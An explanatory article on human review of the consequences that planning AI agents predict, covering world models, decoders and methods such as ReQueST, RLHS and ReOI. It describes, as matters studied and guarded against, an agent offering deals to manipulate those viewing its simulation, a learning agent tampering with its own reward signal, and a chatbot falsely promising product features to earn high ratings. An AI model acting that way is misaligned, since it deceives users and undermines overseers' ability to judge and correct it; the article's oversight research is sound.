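# Human review of what planning AI agents predict their actions will cause

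## How planning agents predict consequences, and the proposal that people review them

A planning agent is an AI system that predicts where its possible actions would lead and chooses among them based on those predictions. The predictions come from a world model, which is a learned model of how a situation changes under given actions. Some robots, game-playing programs and agents that operate software work this way. Because the agent makes its predictions before it acts, a person could in principle review them and stop a plan that they see ends badly. Writers on AI safety have proposed versions of this idea since at least 2012. Whether it can work depends a good deal on what happens to a prediction before a person sees it.

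### From a camera image to an action

One example is a robot arm over a table, with a camera above it. The arm has to move a mug onto a tray, and a glass of water is between them.

The camera image holds thousands of pixel values, too many to predict directly over many steps. An encoder, the first network in the chain, compresses the image into a latent state, a short vector of numbers that represents the situation. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), cites an influential early system that compressed frames of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers. Many encoders also use earlier images and actions, which helps when the arm blocks the camera's view of the glass. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this as $z_t = \phi(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to time $t$. The latent state $z_t$ is only the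 summary that training happened to produce, and Zhu warns against confusing it with the true state of the table.

The next component is the latent dynamics model, which takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state, $\hat z_{t+1} = f(\hat z_t, a_t)$. Many versions output a probability distribution over next states, since the same action can lead to different outcomes. Feeding each predicted state back into the model with another action produces a rollout, or imagined trajectory: the sequence of states predicted for a candidate sequence of actions.

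A rollout is a list of vectors, so people can't see the mug and the glass in it unless someone adds a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into images or text. Zidan and colleagues list the decoder as an optional component that supplies a training signal and lets researchers visualise rollouts. The agent can choose its actions without one.

The choosing takes two more parts. The objective is a function that scores predicted states. Suppose that here it awards up to one point per step, and more the closer the mug is to the tray. The planner then searches over action sequences for the one with the highest total:

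$$a^*_{t:t+H-1} = \arg\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{H} \hat r(\hat z_{t+k})$$

The horizon $H$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and $\hat r$ is the predicted reward. Many versions give later rewards less weight. Others drop the sum and minimise the distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal image.

With $H = 3$, lifting the mug over the glass might score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, a total of 1.6. Dragging it straight across tips the glass over but scores 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, a total of 2.4, so the planner chooses to drag the mug. The world model may have predicted the spill correctly, but the objective has no term for it. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also treats the planner and the reward as separate from the world model whose predictions they use. Human review is meant to catch what the objective omits, since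 a person who saw the predicted spill would reject the plan.

Real planners cannot try every action sequence. A common technique, the cross-entropy method, samples a batch of sequences, rolls each one out, keeps those that score best and samples the next batch around them. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports using 50 sequences per batch and 30 rounds, with horizons of 5 to 25 steps. That is 1,500 rollouts per planning decision, all in latent space, and the planner renders none of them as pictures. A person reviewing such an agent would see only one or a few of these rollouts.

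A planner may execute a sequence of actions whose consequences it never predicted. *LeCropFollow* (2026) describes a robot that navigates crop fields. At every control step, its planner samples action sequences, predicts the outcome of each, and executes a weighted average of the highest-scoring sequences. If one good plan passes to the left of an obstacle and another to the right, their average could in principle go through the middle. The planner also uses a learned estimate of the reward beyond its planning horizon, without predicting the states that would produce that reward.

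Planners of this kind also rarely carry out a whole plan. The arm makes its first movement, or in some systems its first few, then the camera takes a new image and the planner starts again from there. This is called replanning, and control engineers call the general scheme model predictive control. Each new image corrects the prediction before errors pile up. Even so, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) lists compounding error and the exponential growth of the search among the reasons that simple planners fail on long tasks.

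An agent can also have a world model and do no planning when it acts. The rollouts instead serve as training data for a policy, a network that maps the current situation straight to an action. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) contrasts planners, which use the world model to optimise predicted trajectories at the moment of decision, with reinforcement learning, which shapes a policy over many trajectories. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, notes that planning can take a lot of computation at every step. It adds that a policy in the style of Dreamer, a well-known family of agents that learn from rollouts, needs little computation to act, but its behaviour depends heavily on the quality of the world model used to train it. Such a policy also makes review harder, because it can act without producing any candidate plan to inspect.

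### Early versions of the proposal

*Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (Bill Hibbard, 2012) describes a system for testing an agent's design before the agent is deployed. The system first learns a model of the real world by observing people, physical objects, and a population of helper AIs that talk to the people. It then places the proposed agent in a simulation based on this model and lets it act until a fixed end date. Because the simulation is partly random, the system repeats the run many times. Much as forecasters explore an ensemble of weather forecasts, designers would explore the resulting futures by panning and zooming over a map, moving back and forth in time, and reading statistics on human health or wealth. The proposal resembles software for exploring weather simulations that Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had co-developed.

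Hibbard claimed only that these futures show what the agent design predicts will satisfy its motivation, not that they would come true. A designer needs to see this to judge a utility function (Hibbard's term for the objective). This claim is easier to defend than a forecast. If the agent's predictions include a catastrophe, the designer can reject the design whether or not the predictions are right. But a pleasant simulated future is reassuring only to the extent that the model is accurate. The scheme also makes the strong assumption that safe, human-level helper AIs are already available.

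Hibbard also worried that the simulated agent might try to influence the people who view the simulation. An agent whose model of the world includes the test might predict that people will watch, and might offer to work for them in the real world if they manipulate the simulation in its favour. Hibbard therefore required every simulation to finish before anyone viewed it, and he defined the utility function so that nothing after the end date counts. By the time a viewer reads the offer, the agent has nothing left to gain. He called these issues subtle and did not claim to have resolved them completely. He thought the greatest risk came from the system's users, who might be tempted to modify it to act in the real world on their behalf.

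That precaution is hard to apply to an agent at work. When a person reviews a robot's plan before the robot acts on it, the robot has not yet received its reward, and it will receive it only if the person approves the plan.

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared two programs that compute the same best action in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. An "agent" executes the action. A "tool" shows it to the user, along with the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and the other actions that score well, much as Google Maps shows a route for someone else to drive. Karnofsky thought that nearly all modern software could display its chosen action instead of executing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that displaying an action's consequences is far from trivial.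 He argued that the chess computer Deep Blue's reason for moving a pawn is a search tree of billions of move sequences, and that if a machine predicts that a certain DNA sequence will yield a protein that cures cancer, people cannot verify that the protein will fold as predicted.

Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He discussed a type of advanced AI called a "genie", which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, and noted that it could have a preview function that describes what it is going to do before it acts. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on that chapter, raises a good objection. If the genie's picture of what people value is nearly correct, the flaw in the future it is planning will probably be a subtle detail. Any preview has to leave almost everything out, so people will notice the detail only if the genie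 points to it, and the genie will do that only if its picture of human values already gives it reason to question the detail. An AI that doesn't know where it is wrong about values therefore can't tell what to show. This argument assumes that the preview is a summary the AI composes. A full simulation that people can search for themselves, as in Hibbard's design, avoids part of the problem but requires a great deal of searching.

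The labour that review requires came up in a discussion beneath Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. One participant defended an AI that describes its plans and their probable consequences, lets people check them, and then acts. The other replied that involving a person in every medium- or long-term decision would rapidly become impractical. He proposed instead an agent that consults a person with some small probability and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. This saves labour, but people would no longer review most of the agent's decisions.

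*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) proposes "model lookahead", which would reward an agent for the states it anticipates instead of the state it is in. The proposal addresses agents that might overwrite their own reward function. A penalty would have no effect after the overwrite, but a penalty for planning the overwrite still could. The paper describes the proposal in one paragraph, reports no experiment, and credits Hibbard with a similar idea. No human reviews the predictions in this scheme, but it depends on the same assumption as human review, that a bad outcome will appear in the prediction in a form that some check can detect.

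### Five conditions

In the earlier example of the mug and the glass, a person who checks each plan before the arm moves could reliably stop the spill only if five conditions all held. If each condition held for nine plans in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about six in ten.

1. The prediction is accurate. If the world model predicts that the mug will slide past the glass, even a perfect display will only pass the mistake on. The planner can make this worse. It searches for high scores, and as Zidan and colleagues point out, some high scores come from errors in the model. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), which examines language-model agents that predict consequences before acting, found that the predictions themselves can remain unreliable.

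2. The latent state contains the relevant fact. Zhu gives the extreme case: an encoder that outputs the same vector for every image makes prediction perfect and useless. A milder version is more worrying in practice. A latent state can lose whatever has no bearing on reward and still support optimal decisions, as the objective measures them. The spill has no bearing on this arm's reward. So the facts a reviewer most needs, the ones the objective omits, can be the very facts that training gives the encoder little pressure to keep.

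3. The display shows it. A decoder can blur the glass away or draw it upright when the latent state has it on its side. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, report that a planner optimising a single latent score can favour actions whose decoded end state does not match the goal, so the score and the display can disagree about the same prediction. A correct picture of what the camera will see can mislead as well, if the plan involves tampering with the camera.

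4. The reviewer recognises it. A puddle on a table is easy. Yudkowsky's chess tree is not, and neither is a harm that looks like ordinary progress to anyone without the right expertise.

5. The agent does what the reviewer approved. Replanning cuts against this directly. The arm makes one movement, takes a new image and draws up a new plan, so either the person reviews again at every step or the approval stretches to cover plans that nobody has seen. Forbidding the arm to replan would keep it to the approved actions, but it would also remove the correction that keeps prediction errors small, and the approved actions might then lead somewhere the reviewer never saw. Nor does a good prediction guarantee a good decision: in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, even reliable predictions sometimes failed to shape what the agents did as intended.

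## Collecting human judgments on imagined trajectories

The most direct way to show people an agent's predictions is to have them judge rollouts while the agent is still in training. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents one such method, ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". A person labels imagined situations, a network learns to predict the labels, and the agent then plans on its own with that network as its objective. This eases the labour problem, because a few hours of labelling can serve any number of later decisions, but nobody looks at the plan the agent finally carries out.

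### How ReQueST works

Reddy and colleagues first trained a world model on recordings of an agent taking random actions in a training environment, with no person involved. For tasks with images, they also trained an encoder and a decoder. Random exploration can itself be unsafe. The researchers respond that one world model can serve many later tasks, so the exploration doesn't have to be repeated for each one, and that safe human demonstrations or records of past failures could replace the random data.

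Next, a program searches for trajectories worth asking about:

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau} \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is an imagined trajectory, $J$ scores how informative a label for $\tau$ would be, and $p_\phi(\tau)$ is the probability that the world model assigns to $\tau$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the search gives to realism. At $\lambda = 0$, the search may return trajectories that could never happen.

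The person labels every step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model, here a group of four networks trained on the same labels from different random starting points, learns to predict the label. Each label carries a fixed reward, so good steps can outweigh unsafe ones. In the driving task, a good step earned 10 points and an unsafe one lost only 1, because the researchers did not want an overcautious car. One new patch of road could therefore offset ten steps on the grass. In a navigation task, a good step earned 1 point and an unsafe one lost 10.

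The program then retrains the reward model, searches for new trajectories and collects more judgments, repeating the cycle until the person is satisfied. The agent then starts acting, using the world model to predict trajectories and the reward model to score them, and replanning as it goes.

### What each kind of query reveals

ReQueST uses four versions of $J$. The clips in the last column come from Car Racing, a video game seen from above.

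| The search looks for | What the label reveals | Typical clip |
|---|---|---|
| Most disagreement among the four networks | Where the boundary between good and bad lies | Car drives to the road's edge and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as good | Car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Lowest predicted reward | Whether the reward model has the right notion of danger | Car leaves the road as fast as it can |
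| Greatest distance from trajectories already labelled | Situations that nobody has asked about | Car stands still |

The high-reward queries are the closest to a plan preview, because they show what the agent would seek if it started work now. In the navigation task, the early examples showed the agent moving up and to the right towards a goal, and the reward model extrapolated that moving past the goal was even better. The search therefore produced points in the far upper-right corner. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent had acted on it.

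No single criterion was best in every task. Dropping the low-reward queries hurt most in Car Racing, where off-road states are rare unless deliberately sought. In the navigation task, only the disagreement queries made a difference. Realism mattered a great deal for the driving clips. Reddy and colleagues found freely optimised clips incomprehensible even at high values of $\lambda$, and got their best results by forcing each frame to follow from the last according to the world model.

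### Results with simulated users

The tests covered handwritten digit recognition, navigation on a flat map and Car Racing. The baselines used labels only on trajectories that an agent had carried out in the training environment, either by following the current reward model or by moving at random. ReQueST achieved at least twice the baselines' final performance. In the navigation task, its reward model classified every unsafe state correctly and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

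That last result is weaker than it sounds because the agent started training far from the trap and started the test right beside it, so the baselines had almost no chance to learn that the trap existed. The researchers also wrote the rules of movement by hand instead of learning them, and let ReQueST request labels for any position on the map. The experiment shows that labels on imagined states can teach an agent about a hazard it has never visited, provided the imagined hazard is accurate, but it doesn't test a learned world model. When the navigation and digit tests matched the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. All the users were simulated by a program that took its labels from the true reward function, so the experiments didn't show whether people could make sense of the clips.

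### Human contractors in a 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the method with paid contractors and a first-person view. The agent had to eat three apples in an arena. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. One version of the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off. Another contained two red blocks, and the distance between them determined the reward an ordinary learning agent received, so such an agent could tamper with its own reward by bumping a block.

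Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and recorded 15,000 trajectories, or about 10 million frames, for the world model. Judging took another ten hours, about 6% of the total human time. A contractor watched short imagined clips and drew a curve over each, rising as the agent neared an apple and dropping to the minimum near an edge or a block. The first 500 curves covered random clips, and 200 more covered clips with very high or very low predicted reward.

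For comparison, the researchers trained a standard reinforcement learning agent on the true rewards. It ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, and the falls during its training were all slips by contractors. In the arena with the blocks, the standard agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which fixed its reward at a high value, and it barely did the task. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task. Its reward came from human judgments of what was in the picture, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks.

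The researchers also removed every trajectory that contained a fall or a collision, retrained the world model and collected new curves. Safety in the test did not change significantly, probably because contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent came near the edge. The agent could therefore learn to keep away from the edge even if the world model's training data included no falls. This works only where people can see danger approaching. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the situation goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly.

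The videos were small, at 96 by 72 pixels, and varied in quality. Some stayed coherent for hundreds of steps and even showed the gate opening at the right moment. In others, the apples flickered in and out, or the whole scene became a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to draw a zero if the picture was too blurry to follow, the same value as for an agent facing a bare wall. The training data therefore didn't distinguish scenes they couldn't interpret from scenes where nothing mattered. It would be dangerous to treat unclear predictions this way when deciding whether to approve a plan.

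The team concluded that their world models were not good enough for testing a finished agent before deploying it, since the models neither stayed coherent for a whole episode nor matched the arena closely. They instead chose the reward model's settings by how well the agent did in the actual arena, which they acknowledge would not be an option for a real-world task. Rollouts were more useful for explaining failures afterwards. When one agent turned away from an apple in plain view, the researchers looked through the rollouts it had rejected and found one that went to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to it.

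### Successors

The world models in both studies are now outdated, but later work has built on the method. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce the time users spend waiting. When they ran ReQueST on Car Racing with a real user, synthesising each 50-step trajectory took more than three minutes, and the best version required about four hours of the user's time. In their own method, DROPJ, the user drives the car inside the world model with the arrow keys and goes off the road on purpose. Five minutes of driving supplied enough material. With the same type of label, the resulting agents scored higher than ReQueST's, though the difference was only weakly significant ($p = 0.06$), and they spent no less time on the grass.

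Changing the question did reduce the time agents spent on the grass. The person watches two short clips and first says whether each is safe. A safe clip gets a label of 1 when paired with an unsafe one, while the preferred of two safe clips gets only 0.75. Agents trained this way left the road significantly less than agents trained on plain preferences, but they also covered less track.

A second person labelled the 600 pairs of clips. Both people skipped 172 of them, for reasons that included hallucinated images and ambiguous driving. They disagreed on only about 2% of the pairs that both had answered and that contained at least one unsafe clip. This low disagreement is encouraging for human review, though more than a quarter of the pairs got no judgment. The method still worked when the researchers falsified 60% of the answers on pairs where both clips were safe, but it broke down once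 more than 15% of the answers on pairs with an unsafe clip were wrong.

Other recent work replaces the human judge with an AI model. In *Learning Robotic World Models with Semantic and Visual Feedback* (2026), a multimodal model compares eight frames from each of two predicted robot videos and picks the one that shows more progress on the task. Its choice makes up a quarter of the score used to improve the world model. The other three quarters come from comparing the prediction with a recording of what actually happened, which penalises a video for showing progress the robot never made.

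### Does seeing the outcome improve judgment?

All these methods assume that people judge an action more accurately once they see where it leads. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *RLHS*, using chatbots that give advice. Developers usually collect a rating right after the conversation, when the person can only guess how the advice will turn out and what the chatbot said influences that guess. A shopping assistant that falsely promises that a television has 8K resolution gets a good rating for it. Liang and colleagues propose first showing the evaluator a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought has the feature they needed.

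For training, a large language model played the customer, the evaluator and the world model. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' actual utility was −0.71. Training on ratings given after simulated outcomes lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18.

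Then 200 people each shopped with the help of one of two chatbots and gave a rating before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

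Before they knew the outcome, people rated the misleading adviser as highly as the honest one. Afterwards, the ratings differed by more than a point. This is good evidence that knowing consequences improves judgment, at least when the consequence is a single fact that anyone can understand. But the participants learned the true outcome, taken from the product list, rather than a prediction that might be wrong. A language model supplied all the ratings used in training, although in a separate check it agreed with the majority of 30 people in each of ten scenarios.

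Liang and colleagues argue that imperfect predictions can still help, because the simulator doesn't see the conversation and so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort them. When they replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. A planning agent lacks this protection because its search for high scores can favour the world model's errors.

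They also prove a limit on what an evaluator loses by seeing only the first $N$ steps of an outcome. If later rewards count less by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the comparison between two outcomes can be off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. It covers only what happens after the display ends, so it doesn't account for mistakes in what the evaluator has already seen.

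### What labels inherit from the world model

People can judge an imagined crash without any real damage. In Car Racing, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that a conventional agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning to drive, all of which are avoided by methods that label imagined driving. But a label describes an imagined state, and the world model determines which states follow from which actions.

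If the robot arm's world model fails to predict the spill, the reviewer correctly labels the clip good, even though the action would cause a spill. Having marked spills as unsafe in other clips doesn't help, because the planner can only penalise spills it predicts. A world model can also predict things that wouldn't happen. Rahtz and colleagues found that if the red blocks were out of view in the first frame, their world model put them in arbitrary places, so they restricted where the agent could start.

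Some world model errors do less harm. The judgment "a car on the grass is unsafe" remains true even if the model is wrong about how the car got there. When Kazantzidis and colleagues cut the world model's training data from 600 recorded trajectories to 25, the model could barely recreate a turn, yet the real car still mostly stayed on the road. With 10 trajectories, the car could hardly drive.

Human labels can also make a world model's errors more attractive to the planner. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) describe a maze in which one rollout reaches the goal in seven steps and another gets there in three by passing through a wall. A person asked which does the task better may well choose the shortcut, and the agent then learns to value an impossible plan. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking which rollout is more physically realistic and using the answers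 to correct the world model itself. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. The answers came from a program that knew the real maze, so it is still unknown how well people would do. People would at least notice gross errors, such as objects vanishing or passing through solid surfaces, which the paper reports even in large video-generating world models. Smaller errors can look realistic, as when a mug clears a glass by a centimetre in the prediction but would hit it in reality.

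## Turning latent rollouts into pictures and text

A decoder produced all the imagined clips that people judged in these studies. When a clip wrongly shows a mug clearing a glass, the error may come from the world model or the decoder, and the reviewer can't tell which from the clip alone. A few recent studies have tried to measure the two errors separately.

### Decoders trained with the world model and decoders added later

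Some designers train the decoder together with the rest of the world model. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, did this for a robot arm, using a model of the Dreamer family. Training minimised a weighted sum of three errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$$

The first two terms shape the latent states and the predictions of them. The third measures how much the decoded images differ from the camera's. All the parts are trained on the sum of these terms, so leaving something visible out of the latent state raises the loss, and training pushes the encoder to keep it. The push is weaker for objects that cover fewer pixels. The images here were 64 by 64 pixels, so a glass covering 5 by 5 pixels would make up 0.6% of the picture, and the encoder could drop it with little increase in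 the loss.

The alternative is to freeze a finished world model and fit a decoder to its latent states. The decoder's errors then don't affect what the latent states contain, so if those states contain nothing about the glass, no decoder can recover it. The advantage is that a safety team can inspect the same agent that will act, even if someone else built it. Retraining it with an image loss would produce a different agent.

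### How a decoder fills in what the prediction lacks

Suppose a latent state records where the mug is but not whether the glass is standing. The decoder still has to output a value for every pixel. If it trains on squared error, its best output is the average of all the training images that share that latent state:

$$D^*(z) = \mathbb{E}[\,o \mid z\,]$$

Here $o$ is the image and $z$ the latent state. If the glass was standing in 98% of those images, the average is 98% standing glass and 2% fallen glass, which looks like a standing glass. With an even split, the picture would show two faint, overlapping glasses, and a reviewer might suspect something. A generative decoder draws one plausible image instead of the average, so the reviewer sees a crisp glass, standing or fallen, without even that warning. Both kinds of decoder do worst on rare accidents, because the usual scene fills in whatever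 the latent state leaves out.

A decoder can also cover up the world model's mistakes. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, first fitted a decoder to encodings of real images and then trained it on predictions as well:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert D(z) - o \rVert^2 + 0.5\,\lVert D(\hat z) - o \rVert^2$$

In this formula, $o$ is the real future image, $z$ is its encoding and $\hat z$ is the world model's prediction of that encoding. The second term trains the decoder to produce $o$ from $\hat z$, even where $\hat z$ is wrong. If the world model consistently places a block slightly too far to the left, the decoder can learn to draw it further to the right. This makes the pictures better forecasts but a less accurate record of the information the planner used, because the planner scores the uncorrected $\hat z$.

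### Three pictures of the same moment

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that plans with LeWorldModel, a world model that learns without reconstructing images. Each latent state has 192 numbers, compared with 150,528 colour values in each camera image. The researchers fitted decoders afterwards for two simulated tasks and kept them out of the control loop. To interpret the output, they lined up three pictures for each stage of a plan.

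| Picture | How it is made | What a mismatch with the picture above it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | The real frame after the actions | |
| Re-encoded | The real frame, encoded and then decoded | Decoder error |
| Imagined | The predicted latent state, decoded | World model error |

The middle picture is a control that passes through the encoder and decoder without any prediction, so the dynamics model can't have caused any fault in it. The decoder may be at fault, but the encoder may already have dropped the detail, so Bansal and colleagues go a little too far in blaming the decoder alone. Faults in the third picture are also hard to attribute, because a predicted latent state may be unlike any that the decoder trained on. As a check that needs no decoder, the researchers also report the latent error, the mean squared difference between the predicted latent state and the encoding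 of the real frame.

In the first task, TwoRooms, an agent has to get from one room to another through a doorway. The decoder for this task is nearly exact, with a squared error 324 times smaller than that from always showing the average image. The example follows a plan of five blocks, where a full block is five actions. The prediction is accurate in the first block, with a latent error of 0.101. Then the imagined agent stalls against the dividing wall while the real one goes through the doorway, and the latent error rises to 1.85. The re-encoded pictures match the real ones throughout, so the decoder did not cause the stall.

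The size of that jump means less than it seems to, because only the first block was complete. The later blocks were partial and padded, and the paper warns that their errors are not directly comparable with the first block's. The cause of the jump is also unsettled. The paper's main text attributes it to a smooth predictor that crosses walls it should not cross, but the pictures show the opposite. Still, the imagined agent and the real one clearly ended up in different places.

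The episode succeeded anyway, finishing 15.5 pixels from the target, within the 16-pixel tolerance. A reviewer going by the decoded rollout would have seen an agent stuck at a wall and probably rejected a plan that worked. The opposite error, where the rollout shows the agent getting past an obstacle that would actually block it, would be more dangerous, and the images would look just as sharp.

In the first task, sharp pictures accompanied a bad prediction, but the second task, PushT, showed the reverse. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The decoded pictures were blurry, but the latent error grew gradually, from 0.009 in the first block of the rollout to 0.074 in the fifth, and the imagined T stayed close to the real one. Bansal and colleagues advise using the PushT pictures to judge where objects are, but not treating their blur as evidence about the world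 model.

A decoder's quality is easy to overstate. The PushT decoder did 7.1 times better than an average-image baseline on held-out frames from its own dataset, but only 3.7 times better on 256 fresh frames. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the first test probably included near-copies of training images.

For approving plans, the main limitation is that the comparison needs the real future frame, which exists only after the agent has acted. Before then, a reviewer can encode and decode the current camera image and check that the mug and the glass both still appear in the decoded image. This tests the encoder and decoder on the current scene but does not test the prediction.

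The length of the plan matters too. The controller reached every TwoRooms goal in its test, but those goals were only 25 actions away. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained their own world model of the same type and used it with an ordinary search planner. The agent reached 20% of goals 35 steps away and none 75 or more steps away. The planners and training differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the failures at longer distances are a reason to distrust decoded pictures of the later steps of a long plan.

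### Predictions from recorded actions and predictions from a search

Caselli and colleagues also worked on PushT with LeWorldModel. They added a second model that looks further ahead and proposes subgoals, which are intermediate latent states for the original planner to steer towards. They found subgoals by searching over "macro-actions", vectors of 32 numbers that each summarise a stretch of up to 15 ordinary actions.

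On recorded behaviour, predictions decoded into pictures almost as well as encodings of real frames did. They scored 0.983 and 0.991 respectively on SSIM, a similarity index on which 1 means that two images are identical. But the extra model made control worse. With the goal 50 steps away, the agent succeeded in 38.7% of episodes, compared with 52.7% without the model. When the researchers replaced the generated subgoals with encodings of real future frames, success rose to 73.3%. The original planner could evidently follow good subgoals, so the main problem was the quality of the generated ones.

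The score of 0.983 came from macro-actions that summarised recorded actions. The search could choose macro-actions unlike anything in the recordings, and when the researchers decoded the resulting subgoals, the pictures were diffuse, with objects in no definite place.

| | Recorded macro-actions | Macro-actions chosen by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the first subgoal | 0.081 | 0.347 |
| Error of the second subgoal | 0.216 | 0.011 |

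The search scored only the distance between the last prediction and the goal. It found sequences that were predicted to end almost exactly at the goal but passed through an intermediate state that was useless for control. A reviewer shown only the final frame would probably have seen a near-perfect success, although the problem was visible in the first subgoal.

Restricting the search to macro-actions close to recorded ones produced sharper pictures and raised the success rate to 48.7%. The rate reached 64.0% when the agent also kept to one sequence of subgoals instead of choosing new ones along the way.

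Blur was therefore a useful warning in this study, whereas in the PushT pictures from LePlanner it came from the decoder. A reviewer has to know how sharply the same decoder reproduces real frames to tell these cases apart. The study also gives a reason to test decoders on plans produced by search. Reviewers would be looking at such plans, and a decoder's score on recorded behaviour can greatly overstate how well it decodes them.

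### Unfamiliar objects

A world model can also fail to track something in plain view of the camera. In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), a robot arm in a toy kitchen had to move a green pepper from a cutting board to a pan. The world model had trained on 500 recordings from this kitchen. For the test, the researchers added objects missing from those recordings, including a cardboard box, a kettle and a pressure cooker.

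The unfamiliar objects appeared in the first predicted frame and then warped, faded or vanished within about four steps. In one case the cooker disappeared from the prediction, and the vision-language model checking the plans approved one that took the arm into the real cooker. The predictions were also wrong about familiar things. In one rollout the pepper vanished, and in another a grasp that would fail appeared to succeed. When the researchers removed the unfamiliar objects from both the predicted and the real images and compared what remained, the similarity score was still just 0.63.

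The decoder is probably not the main cause of the problem. Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned it on 80 recordings that included unfamiliar objects, while keeping the dynamics model frozen. The objects were also visible at the start of each rollout. They argue that the dynamics model has no good representation of a new object, so small early errors compound over the rollout. They did not publish a re-encoded row for these scenes, which would have shown whether the decoder was at fault.

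Their remedy, ReOI, uses the distortion to identify which objects to remove from the camera image. The robot first predicts the result of a routine action. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, compares the first and fifth frames and lists any objects that have vanished or warped. Other software cuts those objects out of the image and fills in the background, and the world model predicts each plan's outcome again from the cleaned image. The software then pastes the removed objects back into every predicted frame, using estimated depth to decide what should be in front.

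| | Task success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified predictions | 20% | 40% |
| Rejecting predictions too far from the training data | 0% | 10% |
| ReOI | 70% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the differences are large. When the agent simply did not rely on the world model in unfamiliar scenes, it avoided most collisions but never finished the task.

ReOI displays composite frames, and the pasted objects are not part of the prediction. If the arm's path crosses the cooker, the gripper appears to pass through it. Chen and colleagues consider this acceptable because the checker should reject any plan that touches such an object. That works as long as contact is always forbidden. But the frames can't show what would happen if the arm nudged the cooker, so a reviewer couldn't tell a harmless bump from a spill.

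A person might have caught the original error without these tools. Someone who saw the camera image next to the predicted frames could notice that the cooker had vanished, but someone shown only the predicted end state would have no reason to look for it.

### From latent states to sentences

Text is the other way to make a rollout readable. The system that Wu and colleagues built, FOREWARN, describes the predicted outcome of each candidate plan in a sentence, such as that the robot grasps the cup by the handle. It works as follows:

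1. A policy trained on human demonstrations proposes 100 action sequences, and the software groups them into six.
2. The world model predicts 64 latent states for each of the six and keeps every fourth.
3. A single linear layer converts these 16 latent states into the format that a language model takes as input. The model is Llama 3.2, with 11 billion parameters.
4. The language model, fine-tuned for this purpose, writes a description of each outcome.
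5. The same model reads the six descriptions and the user's instruction, and picks a plan.

The whole process takes 3.7 seconds. The researchers checked the descriptions against what the robot did in two tasks, one with a cup and one with a bag of crisps. They ran several alternatives on the same tasks.

| What the model received | Model that wrote the description | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
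| Predicted latent states | Fine-tuned Llama | 82% |
| Encodings of the real future images | Fine-tuned Llama | 85% |
| Predicted images from the decoder | GPT-4o | 35% |
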